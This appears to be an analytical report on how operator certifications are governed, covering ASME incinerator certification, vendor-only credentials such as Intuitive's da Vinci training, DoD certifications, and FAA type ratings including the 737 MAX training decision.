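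ASME's *QRO* describes two main levels of certification. (QRO stands for the qualification of "resource recovery facility operators", an older name for people who run plants that recover energy from waste.) Candidates for provisional certification take a multiple-choice examination, and the certification is valid at any plant. For full certification, which is valid only at a particular plant, they must already hold the provisional one, complete six months of satisfactory work as a supervisor or chief operator at that plant, and pass an oral examination. ASME tests general knowledge first and competence at the site later, whereas OSHA leaves the testing of site competence to a crane operator's employer.

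To arrange a site examination, ASME has to coordinate the applicants, the regulator and a board of examiners. Its *Site Specific Process* requires a $5,000 deposit for each group of applicants before scheduling starts. Operators renew their certification by taking another examination every five years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Municipal Waste Facility Operator (QRO)*, an entry in a US government database of occupations.

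The small number of candidates helps explain why no rival certifier has appeared. If each large plant has a chief operator and four or five shift supervisors, only about 300 to 350 people there need certification. Renewal every five years produces 60 or 70 renewals a year, plus newcomers and people from smaller plants. To compete for a share of this work, a second certifier would have to write its own examinations and recruit examiners, then persuade EPA to name it in the rules.

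### Does ASME still run the programme?

The available evidence suggests that ASME still certifies operators. Its programme page describes an online application system and carries no notice of closure, and its *QRO Application Process* says that the society is accepting applications to transfer a certification. However, both pages are undated and come from ASME's development and staging sites, so they could be out of date. EPA provided better evidence in March 2026, when it wrote the ASME certification into a new rule for large plants. The agency would have had little reason to do so if it knew that operators could no longer get certified. But the rule does not prove that ASME is examining people, and EPA has a poor record of keeping its reference to the programme up to date.

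ASME replaced the 1994 edition of its standard in 2005, but EPA's rules for large plants kept citing the 1994 edition for another 21 years, until the 2026 rule, which Earthjustice's *Petition for Review* (2026) reproduces in full. In July 2026 the older federal rule still cited the 1994 edition. Read literally, it requires certification to an edition that ASME no longer uses, because ASME now bases its programme on the 2005 edition.

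The change to the 2005 edition also takes effect at different times for different plants. A new provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, *What types of operator certification must the chief facility operator*, covers large plants whose construction began after 23 January 2024. Their senior operators need a provisional certification from ASME or their state's programme by 10 September 2026, six months after the plant starts up, or six months after they arrive at the plant, whichever is latest. Existing plants will follow under plans that the states must send to EPA by 10 March 2027.

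The new provision requires a newly promoted supervisor to complete the full examination within six months, but ASME grants full certification only after six months of satisfactory work in the post. Elsewhere, the provision accepts a supervisor who is scheduled to take the examination, which may resolve the conflict. Even so, a plant that follows ASME's timetable could end up in a dispute with the regulator over the deadline.

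### What would plants do if ASME stopped?

Neither the older federal rule on operator certification nor the new provision covers what would happen if ASME stopped holding examinations. Plants could probably keep operating for a while with their current staff, whose certifications would expire at different times over the next five years. But a newly hired supervisor could not get certified, and the option of scheduling an examination would be useless because nobody would be offering one. As supervisors retired and certifications expired, a plant would eventually have shifts on which it could not lawfully operate.

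States could create their own programmes. The new provision accepts a certification from the plant's state, but the older one names only Connecticut and Maryland. A state with one or two incinerators would have to develop an examination for perhaps a dozen people, and forensic certifiers already consider a group of about fifty practitioners too small.

EPA could also change the rule or decline to enforce it for a time, as OSHA did over CIC. It can move fairly quickly. EPA's *Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2002) revised the operator training and certification requirements for a related group of plants about seven months after the agency proposed the change. The agency has been much slower on municipal incinerators. In 2007 it agreed to reconsider the provisions that let a less qualified operator stand in for a certified one, and it closed the matter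 in 2026 without changing anything.

In May, environmental groups asked a federal appeals court to review the 2026 rule. EPA considers the parts of the rule severable, so a ruling against the emission limits would not necessarily affect the certification requirement. The case is unlikely to settle what happens if ASME withdraws, since EPA does not raise the question in its account of the rule.

The simplest protection would be to decide in advance what happens if a certifier closes. EPA could accept any accredited certifier that tests to the ASME standard, keep existing certifications valid for a fixed period after a closure, and require the closing certifier to give notice and hand over its records. These measures would give a state or another engineering society time to take over, though they would not create a competitor in so small a market.

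### Competing certificates at sea

Dynamic positioning (DP) is a computer system that holds a ship in place by controlling its propellers and thrusters. Offshore crews use it where anchoring is impractical, such as when drilling in deep water or supporting divers. If the ship drifts, it can drag a diver or damage the equipment connecting it to a well. International standards for seafarers' training include non-binding guidance on DP operators. Much of the pressure to hold a certificate comes from oil companies and other clients, who demand one before they hire a vessel.

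For decades, the certificate they usually wanted came from the Nautical Institute, a London-based professional body for mariners. To earn it, an operator takes courses at an institute-accredited training centre and logs time at sea on dynamic positioning (DP) vessels. Equipment makers own some of these centres. This lets the people who know a system best teach it, while a separate organisation decides who gets the certificate. This is safer than letting the maker do both, but the maker still has a commercial reason to teach DP on its own consoles.

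Mariners complained that the institute had backlogs and refused to count some of the time they had logged. Delays are harmful when one certificate controls access to the work. Rejected sea time is also harder to make up than a failed written test, because the operator has to find another berth on a DP vessel, possibly without the certificate that would help him get one. Some refusals may have been right, since logged sea time is easy to exaggerate and a certifier that checks it will have to reject some entries.

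Two organisations now offer alternatives to the Nautical Institute's scheme. DNV is a Norwegian classification society, a company that checks ships against technical standards. The Offshore Service Vessel Dynamic Positioning Authority (OSVDPA) is an American body that serves the offshore vessel industry. An operator who is delayed at one certifier can apply to another, which gives the Nautical Institute more reason to respond to applicants. If one scheme closed or lost its clients' trust, the others could keep certifying people. Incinerator operators outside the states with their own programmes have no other certifier to turn to.

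Operators and their employers may choose whichever scheme has the lowest requirements. They pay for the certificate, but divers and the rest of the crew bear much of the risk if it is poor evidence of competence. A scheme that accepts sea time another has refused may be correcting an unfair decision or lowering its standard to attract customers, and the certificate looks the same in either case. Clients can prevent this by refusing weak certificates, but only if they know how the schemes differ, and a vessel manager who urgently needs a replacement operator may not check.

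American crane certifiers also compete, but OSHA sets the subjects their tests must cover and requires outside accreditation. Even so, their certificates differed on a point that was essential under the law. DP certifiers have no equally firm legal minimum, so their clients must do more of the checking.

The existence of three DP schemes does not show whether competition has improved the service or weakened the standard. Comparing processing times before and after the rivals arrived would help to show whether the service improved. To find out whether the standard weakened, researchers would need to compare how the schemes treat the same sea-time record and how their certificate holders perform on the same simulator exercises. Until someone publishes such figures, the best argument for having several certifiers is that the work can continue when one of them fails. That is reason enough to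 allow rivals, provided that clients or regulators set a common minimum and check that each scheme meets it.

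## What goes wrong when only the vendor can issue the credential?

ASME is the only certifier for most incinerator operators, but it does not sell incinerators. Operators of some other machines need a vendor-only credential, which a law, a hospital or a buyer requires and only the vendor can issue. Nobody outside the company reviews the standard of competence, the examination or the pass mark.

If one of these conditions is missing, the problem is smaller. Employers can ignore a voluntary certificate they do not trust, and operators can go to another body if it offers an equivalent. If an accreditor reviews the vendor's examination, the vendor still has an interest in the results but has to justify its methods. Employers can also add their own test if they know the system well enough to set one.

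### How the gap arises

Vendors usually become the only issuers of a credential without anyone planning it. When a vendor releases a new kind of machine, only its own engineers know how it behaves, so they or their first customers have to do the teaching. The vendor may treat its software and fault records as trade secrets. An outside certification body would have to begin with a job-task analysis, and at that stage hardly anyone is doing the job. A buyer that wants some assurance about its staff asks for the vendor's certificate because no other exists. The requirement can easily outlast the lack of alternatives that justified it, since the vendor has no commercial reason to help a rival certifier and the buyer has a rule that seems to work.

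Regulators may lack the expertise to intervene, or may concentrate on the product. *Josette Taylor, Estate Of Fred E Taylor, Deceased V Intuitive Surgical Inc* (Melnick, 2015), an opinion of the Washington State Court of Appeals, describes an example. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a surgical robot, the da Vinci System, for removing the prostate after finding it "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. The FDA did not approve the training programme for surgeons who would use the robot.

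### Six ways it can do harm

The vendor has a commercial interest in people passing. Suppose a hospital buys a surgical robot and sends ten surgeons on the maker's course. If four of them fail, the robot stands idle more often and the hospital is less likely to buy a second one. That hurts the vendor's sales within months, whereas a poorly prepared surgeon may not injure anyone for years, and the injury may then look like the surgeon's own fault. Accidents also bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so some vendors may set a high standard, but customers cannot tell which ones do without outside review.

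The course may also leave out the product's faults. A vendor hears about failures from all its customers, so it knows more about them than anyone else, but teaching operators about a fault means admitting it to buyers and possibly to their lawyers. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that before the 1979 accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants built by the same vendor, Babcock & Wilcox. The company had not told its customers about these failures or stressed them in its operator training.

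A sole issuer can also use price and access to exclude people. A vendor that sells maintenance contracts could refuse to train independent technicians who compete with it, or reserve course places for customers who buy the latest model. A hospital with a second-hand machine might be unable to get its staff certified. The vendor might have a legitimate reason, such as not wanting to vouch for work on a machine it has never inspected, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a wish to shut out competitors.

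A credential issued by one vendor may not be accepted for a rival's system. Operators need some retraining when they switch, because controls and failure modes differ, but much of what they know carries over, and the vendor has little reason to certify that part separately. An employer that changes supplier then has to pay to requalify everyone, which protects the existing vendor's sales. Operators may also be reluctant to criticise a product their careers depend on.

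The vendor can change or end the scheme. ASME could do the same with its certification of incinerator operators, but more events could lead a company to do so, including a takeover, a bankruptcy or a decision to drop the product. A law or contract that names the certificate stays in force until someone amends it, even after the vendor has changed or ended the scheme.

Finally, the credential can shift blame for an accident onto the operator. The vendor can present the certificate as proof that it trained the operator properly, then argue that the operator caused the accident by not following the training. That may be true, but an operator who thinks the training was inadequate will find it hard to prove, because the vendor wrote the course, decided who passed it, and probably holds the best records of both.

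### Two supervised operations

Robotic surgery shows several of these problems, although it does not fully meet the definition of the gap. Surgeons use Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci System to remotely control small instruments through narrow incisions. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), a majority opinion of Washington's Supreme Court, reports that surgeons used the system in about 84% of American prostate removals.

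Intuitive required new users to perform two operations with a proctor, or however many their hospital's rules set. Each hospital decided when a surgeon could operate without one. In Washington State, Harrison Medical Center required two proctored operations, Tacoma General Hospital three, and Swedish Medical Center four. A surgeon could therefore have been allowed to operate alone at one hospital and still have needed a proctor at another nearby.

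All of these numbers are far below the number of operations surgeons need to become comfortable with the robot. Intuitive put that number at 20 to 30, according to Melnick, and some researchers put it at 150 to 250. A count of operations also doesn't measure how well the surgeon performed them. Intuitive's requirement was therefore closer to a certificate of training than to a certification.

Intuitive advised beginners to choose simple cases for their first four to six operations without a proctor, which made up for some of the difference. For prostate removal, this meant patients with a body mass index (BMI) below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. The patient should also lie tilted steeply with the head down so the surgeon can see more easily. Melnick calls choosing simple cases a requirement and Owens calls it a recommendation, but in practice surgeons chose their own patients.

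Scott Bildsten, a surgeon at Harrison, had 15 years' experience of open prostate surgery and had performed 80 to 100 such operations. He had watched more than ten operations with the da Vinci robot and completed his two proctored operations. On 9 September 2008 he used it for the first time without a proctor. His patient, Fred Taylor, had a BMI of 39 and had undergone three operations on his lower abdomen. Taylor's size kept Bildsten from using the recommended tilt. Bildsten had told Taylor that he was just starting with the robot.

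Bildsten eventually abandoned the robot and finished with open surgery. Taylor suffered a torn rectum, an infection, kidney failure and a stroke, and he could no longer live as he had before. He died in 2012. The parties disputed whether the operation had shortened his life.

The two courts differ on when the tear happened. Owens writes that Bildsten switched to open surgery after becoming aware of it, while Melnick writes that he had already switched when he tore the rectal wall with his finger. If Melnick is right, more practice on the robot might not have prevented that injury, though it might have spared Taylor the hours that came before. Bildsten knew the maker's advice and admitted that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate". A longer course would not necessarily have changed his decision, but a hospital credential that restricted his first few solo operations to thinner patients could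 have.

### What the court decided

Taylor sued, and after his death his widow continued the case. By the trial, Intuitive was the only defendant left. One of its expert witnesses told the jury that Bildsten had been negligent. Ten of the twelve jurors found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning and training Bildsten.

On appeal, Taylor's widow argued that the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Intuitive relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product meets its duty to warn a patient by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can pass the warning on. The Court of Appeals agreed with Intuitive by two votes to one.

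The Supreme Court reversed that decision in February 2017 and ordered a new trial. Owens reasoned that a doctor stands between the manufacturer and the patient but not between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital has its own legal duty to ensure its surgeons are competent, and it cannot set sensible requirements for them without knowing the device's risks. She compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do. The court also held that strict liability applies to inadequate warnings, so a manufacturer can be liable for them even if it was not careless.

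This ruling addresses one part of the problem, the vendor's control over what others know about its product. A hospital that has the warnings can set stricter requirements than the vendor's. But the court did not decide whether two proctored operations were enough. Taylor's widow had argued at trial that Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons, a claim she did not pursue in the Supreme Court.

The ruling also left Intuitive free to blame the surgeon. Because Bildsten had ignored specific warnings, the court said a jury could consider whether his negligence was a "superseding cause", an intervening act that relieves the manufacturer of liability. That seems fair on these facts, but it would be less fair to a surgeon who had followed the course closely and was still unprepared.

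The case also shows how responsibility for judging competence can fall between two organisations. Intuitive's lawyer told the trial court that Harrison had its own duty to find out whether Bildsten could operate safely without supervision. Yet the number of proctored operations Harrison required was the same as Intuitive's minimum. The Washington State Hospital Association, which might have welcomed a right to more information, supported Intuitive and argued that hospitals were not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. That is true, but the law already required hospitals to have a process for deciding which surgeons may use the robot.

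Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In her dissent, Justice Barbara Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn Harrison but thought only Harrison could sue over it. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) calls the decision an unwarranted expansion of the state's product-liability law. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers it an outlier that courts elsewhere are unlikely to follow, while a commentary on JD Supra suggests it may apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries. The ruling binds only courts applying Washington law, so a hospital in another state cannot count on the same right to warnings.

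Since Taylor's operation, surgeons have developed training that does not belong to any one manufacturer, such as the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery, which teaches and tests basic skills for robotic operations. Hospitals can compare the vendor's standard with these curricula. Surgeons still have to learn the particular machine, and each hospital still has to decide whether to require the independent test.

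### Manufacturer training in dialysis clinics

American dialysis clinics depend on manufacturers for training too, but federal rules give the manufacturer less control over who may work. Clinics treat the water they use to clean patients' blood because chlorine, bacteria and other contaminants in it can harm patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets conditions that clinics must meet for Medicare to cover their services.

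CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix H* (2026), a manual for the inspectors who check these conditions, adopts the wording of a 2004 industry standard. Under that standard, the manufacturer should train operators of water-treatment equipment, or someone else should train them with the manufacturer's materials. CMS adds that companies that service the equipment may provide the training. This reduces the manufacturer's power to exclude people, although outside trainers still need its materials.

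The manufacturer of a dialysis water system does not decide who is competent to operate it. The dialysis rule, as published on CustomsMobile, requires technicians who monitor and test the water system to complete a training programme that the clinic's medical director and governing body have approved. CMS also expects the clinic to audit its operators at least once a year, and more often if it finds problems. Auditors must watch operators do the work, such as collecting samples and testing the water.

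Clinics also have to check the results of that work. Staff test the water for chlorine before each shift of patients. If too much gets past the last stage of filtering, the clinic must correct the problem immediately or stop treatment. Staff normally test for bacteria every month. Clinics that use dip samplers, a simple test device, for this must send duplicate samples to a laboratory at least once a year to check their own readings. If the manufacturer has taught a technician badly, the clinic may notice from these tests before the next audit. Hospitals can't check a surgeon's skill as quickly, because they may need many operations to tell poor skill from bad luck.

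This arrangement is weak because no outside body has to examine water technicians. The same rule does require technicians who care for patients to get a certification from a state or national programme within 18 months of being hired. The clinic's own managers assess the water technicians, and those managers may know only what the manufacturer has told them. If the manufacturer's materials omit a fault in a filter, the clinic's programme and audits could easily miss it too.

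If the manufacturer of a dialysis concentrate distribution system provides no disinfection procedure, the manual requires the clinic to develop one and show that it works. The training provision has no similar fallback, although a clinic that kept the manufacturer's materials could still teach from them after the company closed.

### Accredited certifications and product certificates in the US military

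The US Department of Defense (DoD) has relied on commercial certifications for computer security staff for two decades, and it treats general competence differently from knowledge of a particular product. DoD manual 8570.01-M, *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005), set up a council to decide which certifications would count. According to ISC2, a certification body, anyone with privileged access to a military system (the ability to change how it works, not just use it) had to hold a commercial certification accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

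DoD explained in a guide for its personnel that technical staff with this access also needed training on the operating system and security tools they used. In 2011 the Army announced that either a certificate of training or a vendor's certification would satisfy this requirement. A network administrator might therefore hold an accredited certification in security and a product certificate that nobody outside the vendor had reviewed.

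DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (8140.03, 2023) replaced the older manual and kept this division. To meet its "foundational" requirement, staff normally need approved education, training or certification. Certifications can come from a company, but they must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17024. An independent reviewer must also check that at least 70% of a certification's content matches the core of the job, and a departmental board then votes on whether to accept it.

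Vendors can meet these conditions. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, says it must keep its ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation for every certification on the department's list. Accreditation cannot remove Cisco's financial interest in people learning its products, but Cisco has to show the accreditor how it develops and runs its exams, so these are not vendor-only credentials.

8140.03 is much looser about qualifications for particular operating systems and environments. Each part of the department may require its own training or certificates, and the manual states no accreditation requirement for them. A command could therefore demand a firewall maker's certificate even if nobody outside the company had reviewed the examination. The manual reduces the risk from a weak certificate by also requiring civilian and military staff to qualify on the job. That process covers all the relevant tasks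 and, where applicable, includes a period of supervised work, so the certificate is only one part of the evidence. Contractors have to qualify on the job only if the department writes that into the contract, so the certificate may matter more for them.

ANAB, the accreditor, describes these rules more broadly than the manual does. Its *DoD 8140.03* says that the manual requires ANAB accreditation for all training programmes and all certifications. The manual's section on training instead calls for approval under the department's own standards and, for outside courses, by its board. ANSI (2023) announced that the department had approved ANAB as the programme's accreditation body. ANAB charges for accreditation, so it gains from a broad reading.

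Cisco changed its certifications even though they were accredited. *DoD 8570 Changes* (2020), a blog post, reports that on 24 February 2020 a single new certification effectively replaced nine older ones, including CCNA Security, which was on the Department of Defense's list. The department did not choose the date. Cisco refers to a departmental waiver for its CCNA certification, and it later had to map its certifications to the new 8140 rules.

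Cisco's decision to change its product range could have left qualified people unable to do their jobs if the department had accepted only Cisco's certificate and made no allowance for existing holders. But ISC2's copy of the list shows CCNA Security alongside certifications from other organisations, so staff had alternatives. And when Cisco replaced another of its listed certifications in 2018, people with an active one kept their standing.

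### The case for the vendor

Vendors can reasonably reply that somebody has to train the first users, and that only the vendor knows how. In 2001 an outside body would have struggled to write an examination on removing a prostate with a da Vinci robot, because few surgeons had done it. If hospitals had waited for an examination, they would have gone without the robot or let surgeons use it with no standard. The vendor also learns about failures from every customer and can update its training course as soon as it changes its software. Outside examiners may take years to catch up, a problem that crane certifiers face with every new model. And if the vendor may be liable for poor instructions, it has a financial reason to teach properly.

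Most of this is persuasive about training but much less so about examination. A vendor may be the only possible teacher for a new system, and even in aviation, where governments license pilots, the manufacturer's knowledge of the aircraft is essential. An outside examiner needs the vendor's help to learn what can go wrong with a machine, but can then watch a candidate respond to a fault and judge the response. Even if nobody else can run the test yet, an outsider can ask how the vendor chose its pass mark, how many people fail, and whether those who pass later have accidents. If the vendor refuses to answer, its customers have to trust its testing as well as its technical knowledge.

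Outside review also doesn't have to leave people untrained while they wait. ANAB estimates that accreditation takes three to six months for a well-prepared applicant and up to a year for others. This excludes writing a sound examination beforehand, which could take much longer. But people can work under supervision in the meantime. DoD gives its civilian and military staff nine months to meet the foundational requirement and twelve to qualify on the job, and lets them work until then under a qualified person's direct supervision. Where no suitable course, degree or certification exists, it can accept experience instead, after a team has assessed it.

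For a completely new system, the vendor's staff may be the only qualified supervisors. A vendor-only credential is defensible at that stage if whoever requires it sets a date for bringing in outside review. It becomes harder to defend as people outside the company gain experience. When Bildsten operated on Taylor, the da Vinci had been on the market for prostate surgery for seven years, long enough for outside surgeons to help decide what a beginner should be able to do before working alone.

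## How does aviation use the manufacturer's knowledge without letting it license pilots?

An aircraft manufacturer knows its new airliner better than anyone else, just as Intuitive knew its surgical robot better than the hospitals that bought it. Regulators rely on that knowledge when they decide how pilots should train, but they don't let the manufacturer decide who may fly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots. A pilot who commands a large aircraft or any jet aeroplane also needs a type rating, which is a qualification for that type of aircraft.

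The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the agency's guidance on setting the training for each aircraft type, defines a type rating as a one-time, permanent endorsement on a pilot's certificate, the FAA's word for a licence. Unlike a crane operator's certification or a reactor operator's licence, a type rating does not expire, but airline pilots have to keep up their recent experience and pass recurring checks.

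### From proposal to rating

While the FAA is still assessing a new aircraft, the manufacturer proposes a course for pilots who will fly it, a way to test the course, and the results that would count as success. A Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA staff usually chaired by an operations inspector, then evaluates the proposal.

To test the manufacturer's course, the board picks pilots who have had no training on the new aircraft, puts them through the course, and assesses whether they can then fly to the FAA's standard. If they fail, the manufacturer has to improve the course or its training devices before trying again.

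The board sends its draft findings to the manufacturer, airlines and pilots' associations for comment, then publishes a report that recommends training for the rating. Airlines and training centres write their own courses from this report, and FAA inspectors approve them. An FAA inspector or an examiner the agency has designated then gives each pilot a practical test on tasks that the FAA sets. When a pilot passes, the FAA adds the rating to the pilot's certificate.

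The manufacturer therefore shapes the course but has no say in whether a given pilot passes. It has more influence over the board. It agrees with the FAA in advance on the tests, how many pilots will take them and how to interpret the results, and it supplies the safety pilot who flies with those pilots. Much of this is unavoidable, since someone has to provide a prototype and a person who can keep it safe. But the board will tend to look for problems where the manufacturer's information suggests they are.

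### Training for a new version

Manufacturers often update an existing aircraft instead of designing a new one. Pilots who already fly the old version then take "differences training", which covers only what has changed. By law, airline pilots must take the full initial course except for any parts the FAA has found unnecessary.

To justify a shorter course, the manufacturer lists the differences between the two versions and proposes a training level for each. The board can then run up to three tests. In the simplest test, pilots who know only the old version take a flight check in the new one. If they pass, self-study or a short course is enough. For larger changes, the board compares how the two aircraft handle, then tests whether the proposed training prepares pilots for the new systems. If the handling differs too much, pilots need the most demanding level of training, and the FAA may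 require a separate type rating.

The guidance sets out five levels, with examples of the differences that each might cover:

| Level | How pilots train | How they are normally checked | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or manual revision | No check at the time | A new exhaust temperature limit, marked in the cockpit |
| B | Lecture, video or computer course | Oral or written test | A new audio system |
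| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems | Test on such a device | A new flight management computer |
| D | Practice on a device that simulates flight in real time | Test on such a device | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | Advanced full simulator or the aircraft itself | Full proficiency check | Substantially different handling |

The board can set different levels for training and checking. Its levels for differences training are minimums, but its advice on the initial type rating course is only a recommendation.

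Two versions of an aircraft can share a type rating as long as the differences stay at Level D or below. A notice on Justia (2007) gives the example of the Boeing 767-400, which is at Level D compared with the 767-200 because of its cockpit displays and switches. Each step up in level costs airlines money. Pilots can take a Level B course on a computer, but from Level C onwards an airline needs training devices and has to take its pilots off the schedule to use them.

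All of this depends on the list of differences. Level A is meant for changes that pilots could forget without affecting safety, or that are obvious once someone points them out. If a manufacturer describes an important change as minor, or leaves it off the list, the board may never test the training for it.

### A training level as a sales promise

Boeing's 737 MAX exposed the main weakness of this arrangement. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and it succeeded the 737 Next Generation (NG). Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

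The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of the training decision. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its broader conclusions about Boeing and the FAA deserve some caution. But its evidence on training comes largely from Boeing's emails, contract terms that Southwest Airlines disclosed, and an interview with the aircraft's former chief project engineer.

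That engineer told the committee that Level B was a "design objective". Boeing wanted NG pilots to move to the MAX without using a simulator, because this made the aircraft cheaper for airlines that already flew the NG. In July 2014 it announced that pilots would need no simulator training, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision.

Boeing also had money at stake. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse the airline's direct training costs beyond ten hours. Another passage in the committee's report, quoted by AirInsight, ties the $1 million specifically to a simulator requirement. CBS News reports that the Southwest contract could have cost Boeing up to $400 million.

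The training target affected the aircraft's design as well as the course. Boeing decided against a safety feature, a synthetic airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. This reverses the usual order, in which engineers design an aircraft and the regulator then works out what its pilots need to learn.

In 2015, FAA staff thought that several of the MAX's new systems would require simulator training. The agency nevertheless approved Level B training in August 2016. The internal Boeing email announcing the decision, listed in a U.S. House hearing record, had five exclamation marks in its subject line. The FAA estimated that pilots could finish the approved computer course in about two hours. They also did not need a new practical test, because the MAX kept the NG's type rating.

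### What the FAA did not know

The FAA's list of systems that might need simulator training did not include the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot command by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In both crashes, MCAS was triggered by faulty data from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

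The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing withheld evidence from the agency about how pilots might cope if the system malfunctioned. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". According to KTVQ, six internal reports over several years noted the outcome, and the FAA's rules did not require Boeing to disclose it. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly.

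Boeing also avoided presenting MCAS as a new function, since that could have brought more scrutiny and a simulator requirement. In March 2016, a few hours after obtaining approval for a redesign of MCAS, it asked the FAA to let it remove references to the system from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA shares the blame because it had the authority to refuse and could have asked why pilots did not need to know about software that moved the controls.

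A separate examiner could not have corrected this, even with a stricter pass mark. Examiners test pilots on what the regulator requires and the training course teaches, and neither the requirements nor the course included MCAS. An examiner with no connection to Boeing could have passed every candidate fairly without learning whether they could handle an MCAS failure.

The manual was also wrong about an alert meant to show when the two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and the manual it gave Lion Air's parent company in August 2018 still described a working alert. An instructor using that manual would have taught pilots to expect a warning that could not appear. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, but Indonesian investigators found that without it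 the crew lacked useful information.

### How much was training to blame?

Better training might not have prevented either crash. The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that was off by 21 degrees, which neither the repair company nor the installation test caught. MCAS itself was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and fixing such a dangerous design is much better than training pilots to survive it.

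Some people at Boeing and the FAA put more of the blame on the pilots. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's leaders in February 2019 that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. There is some support for the view that a crew could recover, because another Lion Air crew had landed the same aircraft safely the day before with the same faulty sensor. But that crew had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, whom a normal crew would not have, and he told them to cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down.

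Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed a disabled airliner on the Hudson River, told Congress that pilots should first encounter such situations in a simulator. Simulator time alone would not have been enough, because someone would also have had to include the MCAS failure in the exercise. Still, a simulator requirement would have given the FAA and the airlines more chances to see how pilots reacted.

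Some airlines wanted simulator training even though the FAA did not require it. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one of them out of it in June 2017 and later boasted that such efforts had saved the company "a sick amount" of money. He also wrote that Boeing would not allow foreign regulators to require simulator training. Customers can normally set a higher standard than the regulator's minimum, but these airlines had to decide without the results of Boeing's own test.

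### The simulator requirement

After the Lion Air crash, airlines pressed Boeing to cover MCAS in its training. HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max* reports that the company proposed the lowest level of training. The FAA replied on 1 March 2019 that the proposal "may not meet" its requirements and that the agency would do more testing. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed nine days later, and the FAA grounded the model on 13 March.

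In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX to return to service in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a full flight simulator before flying it.

The agency also changed who tried out the training. Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that before the grounding, the airline pilots in board evaluations typically came from US carriers and did not necessarily represent a range of skill. For the MAX's return, the FAA used pilots with varied experience from US and foreign airlines. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the agency made this its general policy for large airliners in December 2021. This matters because manufacturers sell aircraft worldwide, and a course that works for an experienced test pilot may not prepare a new first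 officer.

### Getting the information to the board

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that addressed the disclosure problem more directly. Under the FAA's current guidance, a manufacturer should tell the board about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The manufacturer should also explain any assumption that pilots will step in and keep a failure from getting worse, and justify how much time it expects them to have. That justification would now have to account for evidence like the result of Boeing's 2012 simulator test.

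The guidance also tells the board to consider all the changes to an aircraft over the life of its design, as well as the differences from the previous version. This helps with aircraft like the 737, where a series of small updates can together require much more training than any single comparison suggests.

These changes are worthwhile, but the manufacturer still chooses what to test before it applies and writes the first account of the results. When airline pilots serve as test subjects, the manufacturer also identifies candidates, but the FAA makes the final selection. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, conceded in December 2019 that the certification system could improve but rejected the view that it was broken, according to Good Morning America. He had a point about pilot testing, since there is little sign that examiners' judgement was the problem. The board needed better information,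 and more willingness to demand it, before it decided what pilots had to learn.

### Drone staff without pilot certificates

A proposed US rule for drones would give companies a much larger role in judging their own staff. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* explains that the present rule, Part 107, dates from 2016 and covers drones of up to 55 pounds. Under Part 107, the person in charge of the flight must hold a remote pilot certificate from the FAA. With limited exceptions, someone must also keep the drone in sight, which makes long delivery routes and pipeline inspections hard to run.

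In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for drones flying beyond the visual line of sight. The agency would authorise the company, and the company's staff would not need individual pilot certificates. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the flights, and flight coordinators would watch over them. (Part 108 uses "operator" for the company, not for these people.)

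According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a drone company would have to design training suited to its own operations, keep detailed records, and make sure that staff are qualified and fit for duty. Some staff would also need a security assessment from the Transportation Security Administration. A coordinator at a parcel company might therefore study its delivery software, its routes and what to do when a drone loses its connection, while a power-line inspector would take a different course.

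The proposal leaves out the practical test by an FAA inspector or designated examiner, which checks on airlines when their pilots seek type ratings. It is more like the new route for reactor operators, in which employers examine the operators, although the NRC has to approve those examinations in advance.

### Should the company answer for its staff?

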